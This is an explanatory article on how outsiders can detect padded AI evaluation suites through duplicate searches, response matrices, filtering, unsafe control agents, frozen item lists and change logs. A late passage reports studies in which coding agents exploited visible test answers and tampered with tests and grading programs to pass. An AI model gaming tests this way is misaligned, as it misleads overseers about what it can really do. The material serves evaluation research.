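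A large change in the mix of items can't show that anyone meant to inflate the score, and neither can the other checks. The new items may even improve the suite, for example by covering a product the company has just launched, and an outsider has to read them to find out.

### Searching the items for copies

To find exact copies, a program normalises each item, for instance by converting it to lower case and stripping punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short code that depends on the whole text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so sorting the hashes puts copies next to each other. The hashed text should include the answer options and any attached document, because the same question can appear in two items with different documents.

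Benchmark designers usually remove exact copies before release, but some get through. Gupta, Ross and colleagues found in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) that identical questions made up 1.2% of MMLU, or about 170 of its 14,042 questions. In ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the figure was 0.2%.

Changing one word changes the hash, so lightly edited copies need a different method. Take three requests to the customer-service agent:

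- Please tell me the home address of Maria Lopez
- Please tell me the home address of John Smith
- Where does Maria Lopez live?

The two longer requests contain seven three-word sequences each. They share five, and together they contain nine different ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/9, or about 0.56.

Comparing every pair this way is slow in a large suite. MMLU's questions, for example, form nearly 99 million pairs. MinHash reduces the work by giving every word sequence a random number and keeping only the smallest number in each item. Two items have the same smallest number if they share the lowest-numbered sequence in their combined set, and the probability of this is their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 sets of random numbers gives each item a signature of 100 numbers. The signatures of the two longer requests would match in about 56 places, give or take five. A program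 can then group items by parts of their signatures and compare only items in the same group.

"Where does Maria Lopez live?" asks for the same information as the request for Maria Lopez's address, but it shares no three-word sequence with either of the others, so its similarity to both is zero. Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates and looked for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning. They wrote their own semantic duplicates of benchmark items, and cosine similarity usually detected these better than word overlap did.

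Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of test items. They checked the 100 closest matches for each item and found at least one semantic duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 77.5% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test material from the data. The study looked for overlap between training data and tests, but the same search can also find duplicates within a suite.

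It also provides a rough guide to thresholds. Across 128,408 pairs, almost none with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those with the highest similarities were. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6, though a different embedding model or kind of text may need another one. Since some of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates, a person should read the flagged pairs before anyone removes an item.

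They also trained language models to do this reading. For MBPP, 97.7% of the pairs that the model flagged were duplicates, and the published figures imply that it found about 89% of the duplicates. But duplicates made up a quarter of the pairs in that test. If they made up 1%, which is more realistic for a suite, only about 56% of the flagged pairs would be duplicates at the same error rates. Another language model produced the training labels, using a definition of "duplicate" that is too broad for this purpose. A training text counted as a duplicate if it set a harder task that included the test item's task, but within a suite the harder version may well be worth keeping.

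Gupta and colleagues used embeddings to find similar questions within each benchmark, choosing each benchmark's threshold from the spread of distances between its questions. The search flagged 12.6% of ARC and 8.9% of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They read 100 of the questions removed as similar and found that 93 were similar to another question, five were borderline and two were not similar. This check measures how often the search flagged questions wrongly, but not how many copies it missed.

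Items with similar wording can test different things. "What is the home address on my account?" and "What is the home address on my neighbour's account?" differ by one word, but the agent should answer the first and refuse the second. Before treating two items as copies, an outsider should check whether systems that pass one also pass the other.

### Screening with a response matrix

In a response matrix, an item that every system passes is a column of passes. Two items with identical columns may be copies, even if they are worded very differently.

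Agreement between the results on two items is weak evidence of duplication when the items are easy. If systems pass each of two unrelated items 95% of the time, the results will agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), compared with 50% for two items with pass rates of 50%. Agreement is also weaker evidence when few systems have been tested. A suite of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, and the table gives the number that would agree on every system if the results on different items were unrelated.

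| Pass rate of every item | 10 systems | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 122 pairs | 0.1 pairs |
| 95% | about 46,000 pairs | about 17,000 pairs |

Real suites would have more such pairs, because strong systems tend to pass both items and weak ones tend to fail both. A matrix of 20 systems can therefore reveal copies of moderately difficult items, but it is nearly useless for finding copies of easy ones. Copies of easy items raise scores the most, and an outsider has to go back to the text to find them.

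An item response model can find items that do little to separate strong systems from weak ones. Qu and colleagues propose treating a discrimination estimate near zero as a sign that an item is redundant, and their method was fast enough for a benchmark of 12,032 questions. They also found, across seven benchmarks, that rankings by estimated ability differed more from rankings by average accuracy when items varied more in discrimination. This suggests that uninformative items affect the order of models as well as their scores.

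Their model doesn't allow negative discrimination, so an item that strong systems fail more often than weak ones would get an estimate of about zero, as an uninformative item would. It also treats ability as a single quantity, so an item that tests an unusual skill may look useless.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the matrix to find faulty items. They start by assuming, as people often do when they report an average, that the average captures everything the results reveal about a system's ability. If that is true, and results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, then all items must have the same discrimination. So no two items can be negatively correlated, because a system that passes one is at least as likely as other systems to pass the other. They compute each item's average correlation with the rest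 and send the items with the lowest averages to experts.

Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of real flaws, 42 of the 50 (84%) had them. The grader for one arithmetic question in GSM8K accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the faulty questions were revised and second from the top afterwards.

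A flaw in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench let models pass by misunderstanding the request. One prompt tested whether models would write a negative stereotype by asking, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better.

Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is feasible for a public benchmark but probably not for a company's private suite. Their statistic is also poor at detecting padding. An item that every system passes has no correlation with anything, because its results never vary. Duplicate items raise each other's average correlation, so a group of 50 near-duplicates could look like the soundest part of a suite.

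In a safety suite, the statistic could flag valid items. Overcautious chatbots fail the harmless requests and permissive ones fail the harmful requests, so scores on the two kinds of item can be negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can arise when a test measures several abilities. They use the statistic to choose which items experts read, not to delete items automatically.

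### Removing easy and similar items

An outsider can also remove the suspect items and check how the scores change. Gupta and colleagues call their version SMART filtering. They ran seven leading open models and counted a question as easy if all seven answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. They then deleted 90% of the easy questions, half of each group of similar questions, and every question the seven models could answer from the options alone, which may be a sign of leaked test data.

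| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Share counted as easy | Best model before | Best model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 84.1% | 74.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 88.5% | 84.5% |

The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 on each benchmark, but the gaps between their scores grew. On ARC, the gap between the best and worst of 11 models widened from 20 points to 31.

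The filter deletes questions because leading models answer them correctly, so those models' scores were bound to fall whether or not anyone had padded the benchmarks. After filtering, ARC scores agreed more closely with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena (the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85), which is better evidence that the filter helped. The correlations for the other two benchmarks barely changed.

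The result also depends on the panel of models. With four models instead of seven, the filter removed about 50% of MMLU rather than 43%, since a smaller panel is more likely to be unanimous. Gupta and colleagues also tried to filter out faulty questions by flagging those that every model confidently got wrong. They dropped that step because nearly half of the flagged MMLU questions had correct answer keys.

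Pruning by past results is dangerous for critical items. Gupta and colleagues delete a random 90% of the easy questions and keep the rest to check that later models can still answer them. That is sensible for a knowledge test, but on average it would also delete nine of every ten critical items that all current agents confidently pass. If every current agent protects the customer's home address, for example, the item that tests this would probably be deleted, although it may be the only one that would catch a future agent that gives the address away. An evaluator should mark critical items before pruning and exempt them.

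A filter can also remove a whole subject. Gupta and colleagues deleted all 895 of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions before the main filtering. They did this because the questions differ in form from the rest and because automating moral judgment raises conceptual problems, not because models found them easy. Someone comparing MMLU scores before and after filtering would need to know this.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, which aims to get the result of a full benchmark from fewer items. It distinguishes compression from benchmark repair, which changes the result on purpose by removing bad items. A successful compression preserves the inflated score of a padded suite. If the agent scores 90% on a padded suite of 100 items, a good 20-item version will also give about 90%. The review treats SMART filtering and later filters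 such as DatBench, a 2026 project for models that handle images, as borderline cases. These filters keep hard or discriminating items and report the score on them directly.

Some studies have closely matched a full benchmark's results using fewer than 20% of its items, but Ling and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark. A shortened benchmark can preserve the overall ranking but distort the gaps between models or swap two models with close scores. Items chosen using older models' results may also work poorly for newer models, and in that case a random sample can do about as well as an elaborate selection method.

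Ling and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any short version with a random sample of the same size, and testing it on models that were not used to choose the items. They also advise checking rare, extreme errors when these could change a decision, which is particularly important for safety suites. If the agent fails the address item, deleting that item from the 100-item suite raises the agent's score only from 90% to 90.9%, so the deletion would be hard to notice from the average.

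### Testing a system known to be unsafe

An outsider who can run the suite can test systems that ought to fail. The simplest is a program that returns empty answers, which exposed the grading problem in τ-bench. But that program does no harm, so checking whether a safety suite detects harm requires a system known to be unsafe.

One way to make such a control is to delete the customer-service agent's instructions about protecting personal data and confirm by hand that it now gives out addresses. Suppose the developer has repaired the normal agent so that it protects the address, and the two versions behave identically on every other item.

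| Suite | Repaired agent | Unsafe control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40 items | 31 / 40 = 77.5% | 30 / 40 = 75% | 2.5 points |
| With 160 easy items added | 191 / 200 = 95.5% | 190 / 200 = 95% | 0.5 points |

If the pass mark is 90%, both agents pass the larger suite. One of them is the control, which is known to give out customers' addresses, so the suite is not measuring whether agents protect addresses. If failing the address item meant failing the whole suite, the control would fail both suites.

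Both the control's score and the difference between the two versions are worth reporting. A reader who saw 95.5% and 95% would probably think the agents were equally safe, especially since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Each control tests the suite for one hazard. An agent that leaks addresses can't show whether the suite would catch unauthorized refunds, so the outsider should build a separate control for every hazard that the suite claims to cover. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert small faults into a program and count how many their tests catch. If a suite blocks six of ten unsafe agents, it has no effective test for the hazards that the other four present.

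A suite looks better than it is when the unsafe agents used as controls are crude. An agent that gives an address to anyone who asks will fail almost any privacy item, while one that gives it only to callers who claim to be the customer's doctor may pass them all. An unsafe control that passes reveals a definite gap in the suite, but one that fails shows only that the suite detects that particular behaviour.

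## What should evaluators record and publish so that padding shows?

An outsider can check a suite only with the records its evaluator keeps and shares. Most of the useful records take little work to produce, because the evaluator already has the items and the results.

### Fixing the suite before the run

A frozen item list is a file containing every item that will count towards the score, with its expected result, grading rule, category and weight. Before the run, the evaluator saves the file and publishes its cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly write a different file with the same hash, so anyone who later sees the list can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the original. The check shows whether anyone added, deleted or reworded items after seeing the results. Computing a hash takes one command, but the evaluator can't repair a broken item without issuing a new list and a new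 hash.

A matching hash proves only that the list of test items hasn't changed since the hash was published. If someone padded the list before freezing it, the hash will still match. An evaluator could also freeze five versions, run them all and reveal only the one with the best score. Numbering the versions and posting every hash in a public registry makes this harder, because readers can see that other versions exist and ask what happened to them.

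Hashing each item separately lets outsiders count exact copies, though not reworded ones, and see how many items two versions of a suite share, without publishing the text. But short items can be guessed from plain hashes. Someone who suspects that a suite contains "Where does Maria Lopez live?" can hash that sentence and look for a match. To prevent this, the evaluator can use a keyed hash, which combines each item with a long secret key. Copies still match if the key is the same for every item and version, but nobody without the key can test a guess.

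The frozen file should also list the critical items and the rule for passing, so that nobody can relabel a failed item or switch between a micro-average and a macro-average after seeing the results. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling strategy, the failure rates the test should be able to detect and the decision criteria before any deployment decision.

Advance registration reduces flexibility somewhat. If a test reveals a dangerous failure that nobody thought to list as critical, the company can still block the agent at once and note that it added the item after the run. A change that makes the rule more lenient can wait for the next version.

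### Recording changes and counts

A change log records each time someone adds, removes or relabels an item, with the date, the reason and who approved it. One entry can cover a whole batch of items from a template, so the log needn't take long to keep. Readers can use it to check whether anyone has deleted failed items, which they can't tell from the current list alone. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators who refine a test procedure between runs to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

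The reasons have to be specific enough to check. A reviewer can confirm or reject "Removed item 12 because its expected answer follows last year's refund policy", but not "removed item 12 for low quality". The reasons also have to refer to identifiable items. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for withdrawing its support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-Bench Pro without publishing labels for the individual tasks. Without those labels, evaluators can't use OpenAI's audits to rescore a model's old results on the sound tasks alone.

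A report also needs exact counts of distinct items, rows and runs per item, so that readers can spot repeated rows. "Passed 190 of 200" could describe 200 items or 40 items run five times each. Kaur wants the number of failures in the same unit as the total, which would have prevented the confusion between prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card. These counts take almost no effort to publish. Deciding which items are distinct is harder, so an evaluator who builds items from templates should also report the number of templates.

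Results by category show whether a rising average comes from one easy area. Results by item also let outsiders rescore two versions on the items they share. A list of item numbers marked "pass" or "fail" is enough, so the items' text can stay private.

Full transcripts of an agent's work are more revealing but harder to share. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, cites SWE-bench as a case where they were valuable. The project hosts transcripts for leaderboard submissions, so when people discovered a loophole in the benchmark, they could assess its effect on earlier scores. When test items must stay secret, CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset.

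### A specimen report

Suppose the company tests its customer-service agent in March on the original 40 items and again in June on a larger suite. Its June announcement mentions only a score of 95% on 200 tests. A fuller report would contain these entries:

| Entry | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75% | 95% |
| Verdict | Blocked | Approved |
| Agent version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Date of run | 3 March | 10 June |
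| Date of published hash | 1 March | 11 June |
| Distinct items | 40 | 150 |
| Source of items | 40 written singly | 40 written singly, 110 from two templates |
| Runs per item | 1 | 1 for 100 items, 2 for 50 items |
| Rows passed | 30 / 40 | 190 / 200 |
| Distinct items passed | 30 / 40 | 140 / 150 |
| Shared items passed | 30 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
| Routine requests passed | 28 / 32 | 138 / 142 |
| Privacy items passed | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
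| Critical items | Item 17 | None |
| Critical failures | Item 17: disclosed a customer's home address | None listed |
| Other failures | 9 | 10, including item 17 |

The June report would also include the change log:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Added 110 routine requests from two templates | Broader coverage |
| 10 June | Kept both results for 50 items that the agent passed twice | Rerun after a crash |
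| 11 June | Relabelled item 17 from critical to ordinary | Rare in practice |

The agent is the same version and passes the same number of shared items, so none of the 20-point rise comes from improvement in the agent. The 110 new items raise the score from 75% to 93.3%, and the repeated rows raise it to 95%. If each template counted as one item, the agent would have passed 32 of 42, or 76.2%.

The verdict changed for a different reason. The agent failed item 17 in both runs, but the company removed the item's critical label the day after the June run. The date of the hash confirms that the company finalized the June rules only after the run. The March rules would still block the agent.

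All three changes could be innocent. The company may have wanted broader coverage, its test program may really have crashed, and someone may believe that requests for another customer's address are too rare to matter. The report gives readers the facts they need to disagree with that last judgment without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

### Who may change the suite?

People whose work depends on a score shouldn't be able to change the suite on their own. The agent's developers know its weaknesses, so they should be free to propose items and report broken ones, but someone outside the team should decide what changes. When the developers say that an item is faulty, that person should ideally review it without knowing whether the agent passed. In a small company, a colleague from another team could do this. Repairs would take longer, and the reviewer would still work for a company that wants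 a good result. Kaur argues that only independent evaluation can deal with that conflict of interest.

The system being tested needs stricter limits than its developers do, especially if it is an agent that can edit files. CAISI advises evaluators to prevent agents from changing anything used in scoring and to add checks not disclosed to the agents. It also recommends stating the rules in the agent's instructions and enforcing them, because otherwise a model could score higher by breaking a rule other models follow.

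Two 2026 studies suggest that these precautions are necessary. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgentPressureBench, to test what coding agents do when they can see the answers to the test used to score them. In each of its 34 tasks, an agent has to improve a machine-learning model. The agent can see a public test set and its answers, but not a private test set. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

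In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent used the public answers as a shortcut instead of improving the model in a way that would carry over to the private test. Twelve of the 13 agents did this at least once, and it happened on all 34 tasks. In ten runs of a simpler pilot, every agent reached 100% on the public test but averaged about 81% on the private one.

Under stronger pressure from users, agents first took a shortcut after about four rounds on average, compared with about 20 under weaker pressure. In another experiment, adding an explicit rule against shortcuts reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 100% to 8.3%. That is a large effect for a sentence or two of instructions, but evaluators still need a hidden test. More capable agents also took shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds, though this estimate isn't very precise because it covers only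 13 agents from four model families.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, studies a similar problem in training. Coding agents earn a reward when their work passes a set of tests, and some find illegitimate ways to pass. The team added an automated check on task quality and a monitor that reviews how the agent reached its answer. With both in place, the rate of illegitimate passes on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the legitimate rate rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

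If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. A company that looked only at that rate would have concluded that the agent had got worse, although it was solving far more tasks properly.

The Qwen team also used an automated reviewer to check one agent's attempts at its training tasks. It flagged 3.7% of them for tampering with tests and 8.3% for tampering with the grading program. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60%, so tampering didn't reliably lead to a pass. The agent may have tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing.

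The agents in these two studies used answers they weren't supposed to use, or interfered with the tests. Neither study examined padding in the strict sense, such as an agent adding easy items to its own suite or counting its passes twice, so there is little direct evidence that agents pad scores deliberately.

The evidence that developers pad scores on purpose is just as weak. Researchers have found many copied and easy items in KDD Cup 99, AdvBench and MMLU, but they haven't shown that anyone added those items to raise a score. The main reasons to keep records are that accidental padding is well documented and that most of the records take little work to keep.

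### What do the proposed standards require?

Several proposed standards would make padding easier to see, although none was designed for that purpose. *BenchRisk*, a scoring system for benchmarks themselves, is the broadest. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, went through 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 measures that reduce the danger. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and its risk is

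risk = severity × likelihood

A benchmark earns points for every reduction in risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Limiting the number of runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues convert the points into scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. They publish the mean and the minimum of the five scores, which can differ widely. WinoGrande, a language-reasoning test, has the third-highest mean, 51, but its minimum of 4 ties for 18th place. Seven of the 26 benchmarks have a minimum of zero.

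These scores depend heavily on judgment. When five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. *AILuminate*, which has the highest mean and minimum, shares at least one author with *BenchRisk*. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which they examined the benchmarks probably biased the scores, helping the early ones in some ways and hurting them in others. They also plan to accept benchmark authors' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence. A points system like this can be padded too, because if the list contained two versions of one failure, a benchmark that guarded against it would earn the points twice.

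Kaur's reporting template is more useful for detecting repeated rows. It applies to safety tests that find no failures, and evaluators fill it in separately for each harm category. Besides the counts already mentioned, it includes the correlation within clusters, the effective sample size and an upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for clustering. It also includes how often the same test detects a system known to be unsafe. A suite full of blunt requests that even an unsafe chatbot refuses would score low on that entry, so the template can expose easy items without measuring their difficulty.

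Government guidance is more general. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on the draft and advises evaluators to choose diverse items, check that the range of difficulty suits the purpose and measure the parts of a complex ability separately. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that can estimate each item's difficulty. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Publishing such estimates would show readers how much of a suite is easy.

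NAAIMES notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility doesn't protect against padding, because anyone who reruns a padded suite will get the same padded score. External validity, meaning that results carry over to real conditions, is more relevant. A developer would struggle to demonstrate it for a suite in which 110 of 150 items come from two templates, unless customers' requests are just as repetitive.

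In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in its tests, the steps taken against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for instance, included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but no description of what the test contained.

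The table compares what these proposals ask for on the three points that matter most for padding.

| Proposal | Duplicates | Difficulty | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchRisk* | Enough prompts to keep chance variation small | Measures that delay saturation | Five scores, their mean and their minimum |
| Template for clean safety results | Runs per prompt, correlation, effective sample size | Detection rate on a system known to be unsafe | A separate form for each harm category |
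| NAAIMES guidance | Diverse items | A range suited to the purpose | Separate measurement of an ability's parts |
| EU code | Covered by general validity requirements | Covered by general validity requirements | Covered by general validity requirements |
| Leaderboard audit trail | No specific entry | No specific entry | A second score on any cleaner subset |

To expose padding, an evaluator could combine the template's counts with the audit trail's record of removals and add a list of critical failures.

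Current disclosures fall far short of this. In the nine developer disclosures that Kaur reviewed, only one result gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish severity levels, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Without them, a benchmark has no obvious way to separate a critical failure from a trivial one. Only 72 of the 210 document their known blind spots. These counts don't cover frozen lists or change logs, so it is unclear how many evaluators keep either.

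### Private items and outside auditors

Publishing the items makes padding easy to find, but it also allows developers to train on them, deliberately or not. *BenchRisk*'s scores for the two versions of ARC-AGI show the tradeoff. The private version scores 52 for longevity and the public version scores 9, but they score the same for comprehensiveness and consistency. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low longevity scores of most benchmarks to the incentives academic researchers have to publish data so that others can reproduce their work.

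A private test suite also needs a limit on the number of runs. Competitors submitted about 10,000 entries to the private ARC-AGI test over four years, and its creators suspect that people learned enough from the scores alone to tune their systems to it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* by Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends openness by default but would withhold dangerous material and part of every test set. Developers can use published items to generate similar training data, so ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion would reduce contamination substantially. For private items, it recommends describing how the evaluator created and checked the dataset, perhaps with some synthetic examples. Those descriptions could easily include the number of templates and the number of items from each.

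A public body, rather than the developer, can hold the private items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text. The developer then can't pad the suite, but the public body could still do so by accident, so it should publish hashes and counts too.

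When an evaluator retires a private suite, it can release the items and the secret key. Outsiders can then verify the hashes, search for reworded copies and look for easy items. Release may never be safe for a suite about weapons or cyberattacks. Even when release is safe, outsiders get the evidence late. If the company approves its agent in June and releases the suite two years later, customers will have used the agent all that time before anyone outside can discover the padding.

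Outside auditors can inspect a private suite before the decision without making the questions public. They could recompute the hashes, count the templates, read the failed items and test an unsafe control.

Two developers have given outsiders this kind of access, though for broader purposes than checking test suites. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and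 ask for delays.

Access is useful to the public only if auditors examine the right things and can report what they find, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Redacting the text of test items would do little harm here, because an auditor could still expose the padding by reporting that 110 of 150 items came from two templates and that the agent failed the address item. If those counts were redacted too, readers would have only the auditor's opinion of the suite.

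The agreed scope and the timing could matter more. An auditor whose scope covers only dangerous capabilities may never see the suite used to decide whether a customer-service agent is ready. If the report is delayed, the company may already have acted on the score, as it may have when a suite is released only after retirement. An agreement could avoid both problems by naming the suites the auditor will check and letting the auditor publish the counts and critical failures on the day the company announces its score.
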